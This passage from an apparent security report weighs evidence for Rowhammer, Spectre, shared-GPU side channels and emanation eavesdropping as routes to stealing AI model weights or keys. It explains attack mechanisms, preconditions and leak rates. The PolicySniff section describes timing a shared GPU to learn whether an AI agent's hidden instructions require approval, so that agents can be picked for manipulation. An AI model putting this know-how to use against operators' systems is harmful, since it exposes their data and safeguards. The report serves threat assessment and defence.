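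Some of these weaknesses exaggerate the threat, and others understate it. Running an attack with administrator rights makes it look easier than it is, while a short test or an outdated tool can make vulnerable memory look safe.

### A field test on 822 computers

Heckel also led FlippyRAM, a study meant to avoid several of these problems. The team bought about 3,000 USB drives and loaded them with software that automated every step of a Rowhammer test. They handed out the drives at conferences and universities and also offered the software online. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they received 1,006 datasets from 822 computers, some of which people tested more than once.

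The software first had to work out how the computer's addresses map to physical banks and rows of memory, which processor makers don't document. It used five published tools for this and then tried to flip bits with seven others.

| Stage | Datasets | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted results | 1,006 | 822 |
| Tools mapped the memory | 453 (45.0%) | 371 (45.1%) |
| Tools flipped at least one bit | 126 (12.5%) | 93 (11.3%) |

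Most of the failures came at the mapping stage, though two of the hammering tools can work without a map. Of the 553 datasets with no map, 524 had no flips, so the other 29 must have had some. Subtracting those 29 from the 126 datasets with flips leaves 97 among the 453 with a map, a success rate after mapping of about 21%. Heckel and colleagues get 28% because they divide all 126 by 453.

The 12.5% figure may well be too low. Blacksmith, the most successful tool on DDR4, ran properly in only 299 datasets. Nearly all the tools were designed for Intel processors, and they flipped bits in 15.8% of the Intel datasets but only 1.3% of the AMD ones. ZenHammer, the first tool to work well on AMD machines, came out too late to be included in the study.

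FlippyRAM found no flips in any of its 83 datasets for DDR5, the newest main memory in the study, but a later attack showed that this was partly a result of its tools. Researchers from ETH Zürich and Google published the attack, called Phoenix, in September 2025, a few months after the data collection ended. It worked on all 15 of the DDR5 modules they tested, according to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, and they used it to steal a private encryption key and gain administrator rights. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the error correction built into the chips did not stop it. All the modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, so the results don't give a rate for DDR5 in general.

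Servers have a similar history. Cojocar, Kim and colleagues studied three classes of server at a major cloud provider in *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) and found that none of the instruction sequences from earlier attacks created worst-case conditions for the memory. Servers also generally use error-correcting memory. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the first successful attack on DDR4 servers with that protection in *ECC.fail* (2025), using Intel machines.

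The 12.5% figure may also be too high as an estimate of successful attacks. Most participants started their computers from the USB drive, which gave the software control of the whole machine. It could use huge pages and physical address information, which an attacker running an ordinary program usually lacks. It also ran for a long time, eight hours by default, and on one computer the first flip took more than ten hours. The study never attempted a complete attack, so it counted any flip, even one that would have been useless to an attacker. Heckel and colleagues say that turning their software into a real attack would take serious engineering effort.

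Something other than Rowhammer may have caused a few of the flips. One of the older tools produced 34 flips across 33 datasets, or about one each, and a single flip is hard to distinguish from an ordinary memory fault. Many of the computers were also old enough to use DDR3, which had the highest rate in the study (27%, against 9% for DDR4).

Heckel and colleagues conclude that 12.5% is "enough to be a practical vector for threat actors", and they think better techniques could raise the share to between 20% and 40%. Their conclusion is reasonable for a criminal who attacks thousands of computers and doesn't care which attacks succeed, but it is less useful for predicting an attack on one company. A data centre may contain thousands of nearly identical servers, so its own share could be much closer to zero or to 100%. There is a hint of this in the FlippyRAM data. One memory speed had an unusually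 high rate of 43%. Of the 59 vulnerable modules at that speed, 54 were in systems tested for 60 hours, the setting the team used for the computer rooms at its own institution.

### Thirteen months of attacks on graphics processors

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on GPU memory until Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. Their attack, GPUHammer, produced only eight flips across four banks of memory, but a single well-placed flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

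NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The version on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. ECC slows some AI workloads by up to 10%, and not every cloud provider turns it on. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* quotes NVIDIA as saying the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings.

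Three more attacks appeared in April 2026. GDDRHammer and GeForge used flips on the GPU to read and write the main memory of the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that both needed the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and many computers leave it off by default. Within days, *GPUBreach* (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. It exploits the trust that the GPU's driver, which runs with high privileges on the host, places in the GPU.

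ECC still stopped all four attacks. In August 2026 Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that it could fail as well.

| Attack | Hardware | Preconditions, besides running code on the GPU | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, July 2025 | RTX A6000 | ECC off; victim shares the GPU | 16 flips per gigabyte; ruined an AI model's accuracy | NVIDIA advised turning on ECC |
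| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | RTX A6000 | ECC off; IOMMU off | 758 flips per gigabyte; full access to the host's memory | ECC remained the recommended defence |
| GeForge, April 2026 | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | ECC off; IOMMU off | 18 flips per gigabyte on the A6000; access to the host's memory | As above |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | RTX A6000 | ECC off; IOMMU can be on | 45 flips per gigabyte; full control of the host | As above |
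| GPUThor, August 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | ECC can be on (shown on the A6000 only) | 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; full control of the host with ECC on | NVIDIA updated its guidance |

ECC and the IOMMU, two safeguards that defenders could have relied on in mid-2025, each failed in at least one demonstration within the next 13 months. Researchers progressed quickly partly because they could borrow from a decade of work on ordinary computers. GPUThor adapts Blacksmith's idea of hammering the rows next to the target much harder than the decoys. Nobody had managed this on a GPU, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row, but Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also worked out that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every one as earlier attackers had assumed.

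Other limits have not changed. Every attack in the table requires the attacker to run code on the GPU and targets GDDR6, a type of graphics memory.

### Why error correction failed so suddenly

ECC failed because it depends on flips being rare. If flips land at random, the expected number of data blocks containing two flips is roughly

n² ÷ 2N

where n is the number of flips in a memory bank and N is the number of blocks. Ten times as many flips therefore produce about a hundred times as many double flips.

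GDDRHammer caused about 95 flips per bank on the A6000, where each bank has about 8.4 million blocks. The formula predicts one double flip in roughly every 1,900 banks. The whole card has only 384, so ECC looked safe. GPUThor caused about 23,600 flips per bank on the A5000, where each bank has about 4.2 million blocks. The formula predicts 66 double flips per bank, and Lin and colleagues observed an average of 77, so a faster method of hammering was enough to overcome ECC.

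GPUThor's headline figure, up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, illustrates the comparison problem in Rowhammer research. It compares GPUThor's result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's published result on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same A5000, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips. On the A6000, it produced about 2,600 times as many. They tested one card of each model, so nobody can yet say whether the A5000 design is especially weak or only the card they rented.

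The number of flips also overstates the practical gain on some hardware. With ECC off, a complete attack on the A5000 took 6.9 minutes with GPUHammer's method and 0.6 minutes with GPUThor's. On the A6000, the time fell much more, from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

### What GPUThor ran and what it inferred

Press accounts of GPUThor differ. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that it defeats ECC, takes over the host and affects four models of card, which could suggest that it does both on all four. Kaspersky more cautiously says the work explores the possibility of attacking older GPUs. The paper makes clear what happened on which card.

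| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An attacker can take control of GPU memory with ECC off | Run on all four cards, in about a minute |
| An attacker can crash the GPU with ECC on | Run on the A6000, about once an hour |
| The A5000 would crash every 20 minutes with ECC on | Estimated from its flips with ECC off |
| Repeated crashes would make a cloud GPU unavailable 22.7% of the time | Calculated from the A6000's crash rate and another study's repair times |
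| An attacker can take over the host with ECC and the IOMMU both on | Run on the A6000, using the only triple flip the team found with ECC on |
| An attacker can take over the host with ECC on and the IOMMU off | Run on the A6000, using double flips |
| The method could extend to newer GPUs | Suggested by the researchers, who found no flips on those they tested |

The team owned only the A6000 and rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC. The tests on the rented cards therefore come close to a production demonstration, although the researchers attacked only their own virtual machines. They defeated ECC only in the laboratory, on a single card.

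Rowhammer can beat ECC in two ways. Three flips in one block can look like a single error, so the code "corrects" the wrong bit and lets the program continue. Two flips trigger an alarm, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data during that time. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough to take over the host. The double-flip attack also assumes that the attacker has already used a side channel to find where the host's operating system keeps certain data.

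Preparation took about four days on the A6000, and the final attack takes less than two minutes. During preparation, the attacker has to find suitable bit flips on that particular card without causing an uncorrectable error, because the card replaces a row of memory after one. An intruder on a long-running workstation could perhaps wait four days, but a cloud customer whose jobs move between cards might have to start again on each new card.

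An attentive administrator might notice the preparation, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise would be suspicious. But Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple flip doesn't cause the card to replace the row.

### The memory in AI data centres

NVIDIA's main data-centre chips for training and running large AI models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one GPU with HBM, the A30, and found no bit flips. They also found none on several newer or different cards with graphics memory, including the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards.

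The absence of flips on the other cards is useful but not strong evidence that they are safe. The team tested one gigabyte of memory per card, which would have been more than enough to reveal flips as common as those on the A6000. But the access patterns were designed around the defence in one kind of GDDR6 memory. A different defence could block those patterns and still fail against other patterns, as happened with DDR5.

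Olgun and colleagues reported Rowhammer bit flips in HBM2 chips in 2023, using a test board that controls the memory directly. The record doesn't include an attack by a program running on an AI accelerator. Newer versions of HBM also have error correction inside the chip. Lin and colleagues expect that multiple flips could defeat it, but they haven't tried. The published evidence therefore supports a laboratory grade for the effect in HBM2, and only a theoretical grade for using it to attack the chips that hold the largest models.

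### What a flipped bit can do for a thief

Rowhammer changes data rather than copying it, so GPUHammer's attack on an AI model was sabotage and would not help someone who wants a working copy of the model.

Bit flips can help a thief indirectly by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which record which memory each program may use. The GPUBreach researchers used this method to read a language model's weights from GPU memory and secret keys from an encryption library, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. Encrypting the weights in storage wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the GPU normally needs them unencrypted to run the model.

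Rowhammer can also leak data more directly. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can learn about those rows by watching for flips in memory the attacker is allowed to read. Kwong and colleagues demonstrated this attack, called RAMBleed, on ordinary computers in 2020. It recovers data bit by bit, so it suits keys better than weights.

The hardest precondition for weight theft is running code on the right machine. A customer who sends questions to a chatbot doesn't choose the code that runs on the GPU. A company that runs its best model on its own accelerators has little reason to share them with strangers. An insider with permission to run jobs on those machines, or an intruder who had already broken in, would be most able to use Rowhammer there.

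The size of a large model is another obstacle. The A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would fill 21 cards, and reading one would yield only a fragment. Control of the host computer is more valuable because it may provide passwords, keys or network access to the rest of the weights. The thief would still have to copy a very large amount of data out of the company without being stopped.

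An attacker would therefore use Rowhammer in a theft to turn limited access to a machine into full control of it. Ordinary software flaws can do the same, often with much less preparation. Rowhammer's main advantage for the attacker is that the weakness is in the hardware. A company can fix a software flaw in a day, but if its memory chips are vulnerable and the available settings don't protect them, it may have to replace the hardware.

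## What happens when side-channel attacks are tried on live cloud systems?

Some of the side-channel attacks that researchers have tried on commercial cloud services have worked. One team recovered a web server's private key on Google Cloud, and another recovered a login token on Cloudflare's live service. Both teams had the operators' permission and attacked only their own accounts. These tests are stronger evidence than most of the evidence on Rowhammer, because the researchers hadn't set up the hardware, software or defences themselves.

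### How a Spectre attack reads another customer's data

Cloud companies divide a physical server, called the host, into virtual machines and rent them to different customers. A program called the hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart, but they share the host's processors. A processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next. If a program has to check a request before reading some data, the processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the data early.

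A Spectre attack exploits a wrong prediction:

1. The attacker makes a series of legitimate requests, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then requests data that the check should block. The processor reads the secret before the check finishes.
3. The program's next instruction uses the secret to choose which of two places in memory to read, and the processor copies the contents of that place into its cache.
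4. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the copy stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each place, and the faster one reveals one bit of the secret.

Removing the root cause would slow processors down a lot, so manufacturers and cloud companies have mostly blocked the known ways of exploiting it.

### Why experts doubted the threat to clouds

For years, many experts doubted that anyone could carry out such an attack in a real cloud. The two reads in the last step differ in duration by only a few nanoseconds, and other customers' programs constantly disturb the cache. The attacker also doesn't know which version of the hypervisor the host runs, or where the secret is among hundreds of gigabytes of memory. VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, adds that the attacks require rare expertise, leak data slowly and unreliably, and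 work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim.

Early research did little to answer these doubts. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that most papers assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the victim's computer. Someone who can do that has much simpler ways to steal data. Kaspersky considers Spectre a more serious threat in clouds, where anyone can legitimately rent space on a machine that holds other people's data.

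### A key recovered on Google Cloud

In *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested these doubts by combining two weaknesses that cloud companies believed they had under control. One is L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in older Intel processors that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the fastest cache of the processor core it runs on. Cloud companies responded in 2018 by clearing that cache at certain moments and preventing different customers from using one core at the same time. But the hypervisor still shares the core with each customer, so its data can enter the cache. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such a brief opportunity.

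The other weakness is a fragment of hypervisor code that performs the second step of a Spectre attack but not the third. It can make the processor read forbidden data but can't reveal what the data are. Such fragments are common, and developers generally considered them harmless. The researchers used one to load memory of their choice into the cache, then used L1TF to read it.

The researchers rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts, and neither Google nor Amazon Web Services (AWS) told them which software or defences the hosts used. They worked out much of the hosts' memory layout by comparing leaked data with their own machine, which ran similar open-source software.

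On mostly idle Google hosts, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the web server's complete private key, in 14.2 hours on average. The researchers then added three virtual machines that put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network, and sent the web server 100 requests a second. All ten attempts under these conditions succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but the results show that noise is less of an obstacle than many experts had assumed.

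Most of the time went on finding the key:

| Step | Average time on idle hosts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Find a starting point in the host's memory | 10.9 hours | 76% |
| Find the victim's virtual machine | 2.6 hours | 18% |
| Find the web server's program inside it | 0.3 hours | 2% |
| Read the key | 0.4 hours | 3% |

The first step depended on luck and took from half an hour to three days. At the speed the team used, about half the bytes were misread on Google's machines, compared with about 5% on AWS, because of a defence that Google has not described publicly. The researchers compensated by checking their results as they went. For example, the key consists of two prime numbers, and a misread number would almost certainly not be prime.

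### Why the attack failed on AWS

On AWS, the same method read some of the hypervisor's own data, none of it sensitive, and revealed that the victims' virtual machines existed, but it could not read anything inside them. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, the range of memory the hypervisor can reach directly, so the code fragment could not bring that memory into the cache. AWS had adopted this broad defence before anyone demonstrated the attack. Both companies also had the narrower defences against L1TF, but these did not stop the attack.

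Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug bounty programme had ever given. Both companies reproduced the attack. The team spent several months developing and running it on the two clouds, and neither company's monitoring detected it, although Google has had a system to detect certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that such attacks are not happening.

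### What Rain leaves open

To protect other customers, the researchers used sole-tenant hosts, physical machines reserved for one customer. AWS and Google confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software, so the attack should work there too. A criminal who will take anyone's keys can rent a virtual machine and attack whoever else is on the host. But a spy who wants a particular AI company's keys has to share a host with it, and *Rain* did not test how hard that is. If the company rents whole machines, the spy can't get onto them this way.

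The attack also requires an old processor, because among Intel servers only those of the Skylake generation and earlier have the L1TF flaw. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might use affected processors. The companies don't publish how many machines of each type they run. Linux developers have since fixed the code fragment, AWS and Google have deployed the fix, and Google has added a broader defence with a similar purpose to AWS's. Other cloud companies with old processors may still be at risk if they have not updated their software.

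As with Rowhammer, RAND's score for this attack depends on which row a planner chooses. Seven researchers working for some months fit its description of OC3, where the score is 1 if the planner treats the attack as a side channel and 3 if the planner treats it as a reported flaw without a full fix. The 3 is fairly accurate for a syndicate looking for any vulnerable customer on an unpatched cloud, but it would be too high for the same syndicate trying to reach one AI company that doesn't share its machines.

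### VMScape

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, attacks a different part of the host. An ordinary program on the host, such as the widely used QEMU, does much of the work of running a virtual machine. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, hardware defences had dealt with the most obvious way for a virtual machine to influence the host's predictions but had left gaps. VMScape uses one of these gaps to make QEMU leak its own memory.

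The VMScape attack read 32 bytes per second with nearly 100% reliability on a recent AMD processor. Finding and leaking a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. The researchers used an unmodified copy of QEMU but did not attack a commercial cloud, so VMScape remains a laboratory demonstration.

VMScape affects much newer hardware than the attack in *Rain*, including every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to the fifth. Kaspersky says the only Intel processors it works on are the Coffee Lake generation, from 2017, while the *VMSCAPE* page in the Linux kernel documentation lists several other Intel generations as affected, some of them recent. Kaspersky is describing the attack as the researchers built it, whereas the Linux developers probably want to patch every processor with the underlying weakness. Linux now has a fix that has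 little effect on performance. Kaspersky adds that AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines gives further protection, and considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely.

### Cloudflare's test of its own service

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' small programs on servers around the world. To start them quickly, Cloudflare puts thousands of customers' programs into a single operating-system process and relies on the programming language to keep them apart. Browser makers gave up on stopping Spectre within one process and now run each website in its own process. Cloudflare kept the shared process and restricted the programs instead, for example by denying them a precise clock.

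*Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) showed that a Spectre attack was possible despite these restrictions, but the attack leaked only 120 bits per hour. The study also introduced a detector that moves suspicious programs into separate processes. Cloudflare later asked whether newer techniques had made the threat more serious, and Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live service in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*. They recovered the login token at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. The service's defences, including the detector, were active at the time.

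The improvement came mainly from better measurement. A program on Workers could still get the time from another computer, but only roughly, so the team repeated and amplified each tiny difference in the cache until it was large enough to measure this way. Heavy server use slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

Getting into the same process as the victim, which *Rain* did not test, was also easy. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen call it "quite trivial", because Cloudflare designed Workers so that any customer's program can run on any of its servers. How hard it is to reach a chosen victim depends heavily on how a service assigns customers to machines.

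The researchers owned the victim program and had placed the secret in it themselves. They did the work in 2024 and early 2025 and published it in August 2026, after Cloudflare had improved its detector and changed how programs store memory addresses. In September 2025, Cloudflare also began using a processor feature that blocks one program from reading another's memory within the same process. Schwarzl and Pedersen warn that these measures do not rule out every form of Spectre. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years, but Cloudflare's detector had also missed the researchers' own attack.

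### Why the key is the target

The time needed to steal something through a side channel is its size in bits divided by the leak rate. The table compares a 256-bit encryption key with a terabyte of model weights, which is 8 trillion bits.

| Attack | Leak rate | 256-bit key, once located | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 2.1 hours | 7.6 million years |
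| Rain | About 1 byte per second, before correcting errors | 32 seconds | 32,000 years |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 990 years |

An attack a hundred times faster than VMScape would still need about ten years to read a terabyte. Splitting the work among many attacks doesn't help much. At VMScape's rate, reading the weights within a year would take about 990 simultaneous attacks, each on a server that holds a copy. Anyone with that much access to a company's servers could probably find an easier way to steal them.

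Errors matter more for keys than for weights, because one wrong bit makes a key useless. If each bit in the Cloudflare attack has a 99.16% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a single reading of a 256-bit key is fully correct only about 12% of the time. Reading the key three times and taking the majority for each bit raises this to about 95% and takes only 64 seconds.

Finding the key may take much longer than reading it. In *Rain*, the search took 97% of the attack time, so a slow leak rate is little reassurance, and not every attack takes seconds. Frequent key changes help, but perhaps less than they seem to, because an attacker who has already found the right program in memory could probably read the new key in under half an hour.

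The key stolen in *Rain* would let a thief impersonate a website, and a stolen login token gives only the access its owner has. To get a model's weights this way, an attacker would need a key or password that leads to them, and it would have to be in the memory of a machine that outsiders can share. An AI company might keep its weights on private machines but run other services, such as its website or software-building tools, in a shared cloud. Those services could be the easier target if they hold passwords for more sensitive systems.

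### Leaks between users of a shared GPU

Cloud companies sometimes divide one GPU among several customers. Researchers have found several ways for one user of a GPU to learn about another, and these reveal very different amounts of information.

The largest leak, LeftoverLocals, occurred because some GPUs failed to clear a small, fast working memory between programs. The next program could read what the previous one had left there, so the attack did not depend on timing. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD graphics card and recovered about 181 megabytes for each question a user asked, enough to reconstruct the model's answers closely. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, while NVIDIA and Arm said theirs were not affected. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw as medium severity and describes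 a new operating mode that clears data between programs.

LeftoverLocals is an exception to the leak-rate arithmetic. It leaks 181 megabytes per question, so an attacker could collect a terabyte with only about 5,500 questions, though much of that data would be intermediate results or repeats. Sorensen and Khlaaf found the weights of the model's last layer too large to steal completely, so their attack took those weights from a public copy of the model and stole only the small set of numbers fed into that layer. An attacker targeting a secret model would have no public copy to use. Some weights do pass through the leaky memory, and a patient attacker might be able to collect them in pieces, but the researchers did not try this.

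The attack was also unusually easy. Sorensen and Khlaaf say the program that reads the memory can be less than ten lines long and that amateur programmers could write it. RAND gives side channels as a group a score of 1 for amateurs. That is reasonable for *Rain* but looks too low for a flaw like this on a shared, unpatched machine.

The more recent GPU attacks rely on timing and reveal much less. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a main processor and a GPU in one unit. Operators can split the GPU into partitions, each with its own memory and computing resources, but the researchers found that the partitions still share the hardware counters and driver software that decide when to move data into GPU memory. By timing these moves, a customer in one partition could identify the language model running in another with about 90% accuracy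 or better, and could estimate a prompt's length to within about five tokens on average.

*PAGE404* also describes a covert channel that carries about 8,500 bits per second between partitions. A covert channel requires one program to deliberately send data to another, so the attacker also needs a program on the victim's side. An insider could use this one to send out a key in a fraction of a second, but a terabyte would take 30 years. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share the high-speed link between units. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require sharing that link. NVIDIA's point about coarse information is stronger, at least for weight theft, since a model's name and a prompt's length would not help much.

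In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn whether the hidden instructions of an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as sending email, told it to ask for approval before important actions or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who wanted to trick agents into harmful actions would prefer those that don't ask. The instructions slightly changed which parts of the model ran, which changed the timing of another program on the same NVIDIA A100 GPU. From that timing, the researchers identified the setting correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

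The attack has demanding preconditions. The attacker must know the model, both possible settings and the exact tasks, and must be able to practise on the same GPU beforehand. The attack also requires that no third customer is using that part of the GPU. It slowed the agent's typical response from 2.5 seconds to 7.5, which an operator might well notice. Fu and colleagues used only their own agents on research machines, so this is a laboratory demonstration.

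An attack that reveals a model's architecture might be more useful to a thief, who needs the architecture to run stolen weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes Leaky DNN, an attack that inferred the types and order of a model's layers from delays as a GPU switched between users' jobs.

None of these four studies recovered the weights of a secret model. The best-documented danger of sharing a GPU is that it can expose users' conversations, followed by the danger that it can leak information that could help an attacker plan a different attack.

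### Claims that Spectre is in use

*TID-103*, the entry on processor side channels in MITRE's EMB3D catalogue of threats to embedded devices, puts Spectre and its relative Meltdown in the tier for known exploitable weaknesses, one step above proof of concept. According to the entry, antivirus vendors have observed Spectre and, to a lesser extent, Meltdown "in the wild". It does not name the vendors or describe a victim.

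The claim probably goes back to early 2018. Researchers made the two flaws public that January, along with code to test for them. AV-Test, a German organisation that evaluates antivirus products, then began collecting files related to the flaws. It had 119 by 22 January and 139 by the start of February. News outlets reported these as malicious software. SC Magazine's headline was *Over 100 in-the-wild malware samples found searching for machines prone to Spectre*, but the article itself said that the files examined by then all came from proof-of-concept code.

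Security Boulevard's *Meltdown/Spectre Update* reports that the security company Fortinet analysed all the publicly available files, about 83% of the collection of 119, and found that all were based on proof-of-concept code. The antivirus company Avast told eWEEK that the files it had received also seemed to be variations on that code. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, reported that AV-Test itself believed at least the majority were proofs of concept rather than malware.

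The files show that people were copying and modifying the published code. Some may have been criminals experimenting with it, but researchers and administrators also had good reasons to compile the code and check whether antivirus products detected it. Fortinet didn't have access to roughly 20 of the 119 files, so its analysis can't rule out a real attack among them. But a file in an antivirus collection isn't evidence of a victim, and nobody reported one.

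A more serious case came in 2021. Voisin's *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021) analysed a working Spectre attack for Linux that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reports that the attack could extract the Linux file that stores user account details. There was also a version for Windows.

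Both versions came from CANVAS, a commercial toolkit that Immunity sold to professional security testers, according to SecurityWeek. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the Linux version in a real attack and noted that a security tester might have uploaded it. But the discovery does show that a company thought Spectre worth turning into a practical tool, and that copies reached at least one person who uploaded them to a public website, so a criminal could have obtained one too.

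The phrase "in the wild" causes some of the confusion. An antivirus company may use it for any file found outside its own laboratory, while a planner is likely to read it as meaning that someone has attacked a real victim. The known files from 2018 and 2021 fit only the first meaning. On this evidence, EMB3D should rate Spectre as a proof of concept, unless MITRE knows of an incident it has not described. A CVSS user could still reasonably choose "Attacked", because that setting also covers flaws for which an easy-to-use attack tool exists, and CANVAS may count as one.

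## What is known about attacks that need physical closeness?

Some attacks require a receiver, a microphone or a small circuit board close to the victim's equipment. The oldest is eavesdropping on compromising emanations, the signals that equipment unintentionally leaks. States did this for decades before the public knew it was possible. Researchers have since published many ways to get data out of isolated networks using sound, light, heat or radio, but the spies whom security companies have caught taking data from such networks used USB drives. Attacks that place a device between a server's processor and its memory became cheap only recently and have no known victims.

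### A wartime laboratory result

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. In 1943 a researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed a spike on a distant oscilloscope each time the machine advanced. The spikes revealed the text of the message.

Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, whose officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field. According to *TEMPEST*, a history the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, the officers supposedly replied that they couldn't halt their cipher operations over a "dubious and esoteric laboratory phenomenon". They told Bell to prove the danger.

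Bell's engineers moved into a New York building about 80 feet (24 metres) across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text. Today this would count as a production demonstration.

The Signal Corps accepted the result but did little about it. Bell built a shielded machine, but the Corps rejected it because it trapped heat and was very hard to maintain. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. Such a zone extends only 50 feet from its middle, which is not far enough to reach the building from which Bell had read the messages.

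After the war the staff went home, the files were lost and the military forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read text from the same model about a quarter of a mile along a signal line. New rules required signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals masked each other, or get a waiver. Officials based the 200 feet on the largest zone they thought most sites could maintain, not on measurements. Engineers also began testing every other cipher machine, and everything they tested leaked.

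### Signs that others were listening

American officials soon had reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union knew about emanations too. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters produced less of it. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet from a US cipher centre. It was gone the next day. Two years later, searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, along with a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area.

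None of these finds shows that anyone read a message. The microphones are the strongest hint that someone did, because NSA engineers had learned that ordinary microphones, probably planted to record conversations, could also pick up a cipher machine clearly enough to exploit. Sound was otherwise unpromising, because a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone outside the room usually spoiled the recording.

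Later evidence supports the suspicion. Anderson (2020), in *Side Channels*, writes that the Russians became highly skilled at exploiting stray emissions and used them to spy on NATO countries. Historians have also concluded that the Soviets read enciphered messages from the British embassy in Moscow by exploiting emissions from its machines.

### Two operations against Egyptian embassies

RAND credits the CIA with the microphones below an Egyptian embassy, while better-known accounts describe British intelligence listening to Egyptian cipher machines. Both can be right, because these were separate operations, ten years apart and on opposite sides of an ocean.

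The British attack took place in London in 1956, during the Suez crisis. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* describes it as an MI5 operation, code-named ENGULF, to work out the settings of Egyptian cipher machines from recordings of their sound. According to Anderson, MI5 got into the Egyptian embassy and modified a telephone to listen while a clerk entered the day's settings.

*Inside the Company*, a diary-form account by the former CIA officer Agee, describes the American operation, which took place in Montevideo in 1966 and targeted the codes of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself. An American aid agency had offices in the same building as the UAR embassy but expected to move out within a few years. CIA headquarters thought the operation so important that it asked for the flat above the embassy as a permanent listening post. The CIA's Montevideo station bought the flat through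 a dummy company for the equivalent of $35,000, or roughly $350,000 today, and found a family to live there as cover. Technicians were to install a permanent microphone, possibly in the aid agency's offices, and run a wire from it up to the flat.

These details fit RAND's description, so RAND is probably right to credit the CIA. The purchase also suggests that the method worked, since headquarters is unlikely to have paid for a permanent post after a failed trial.

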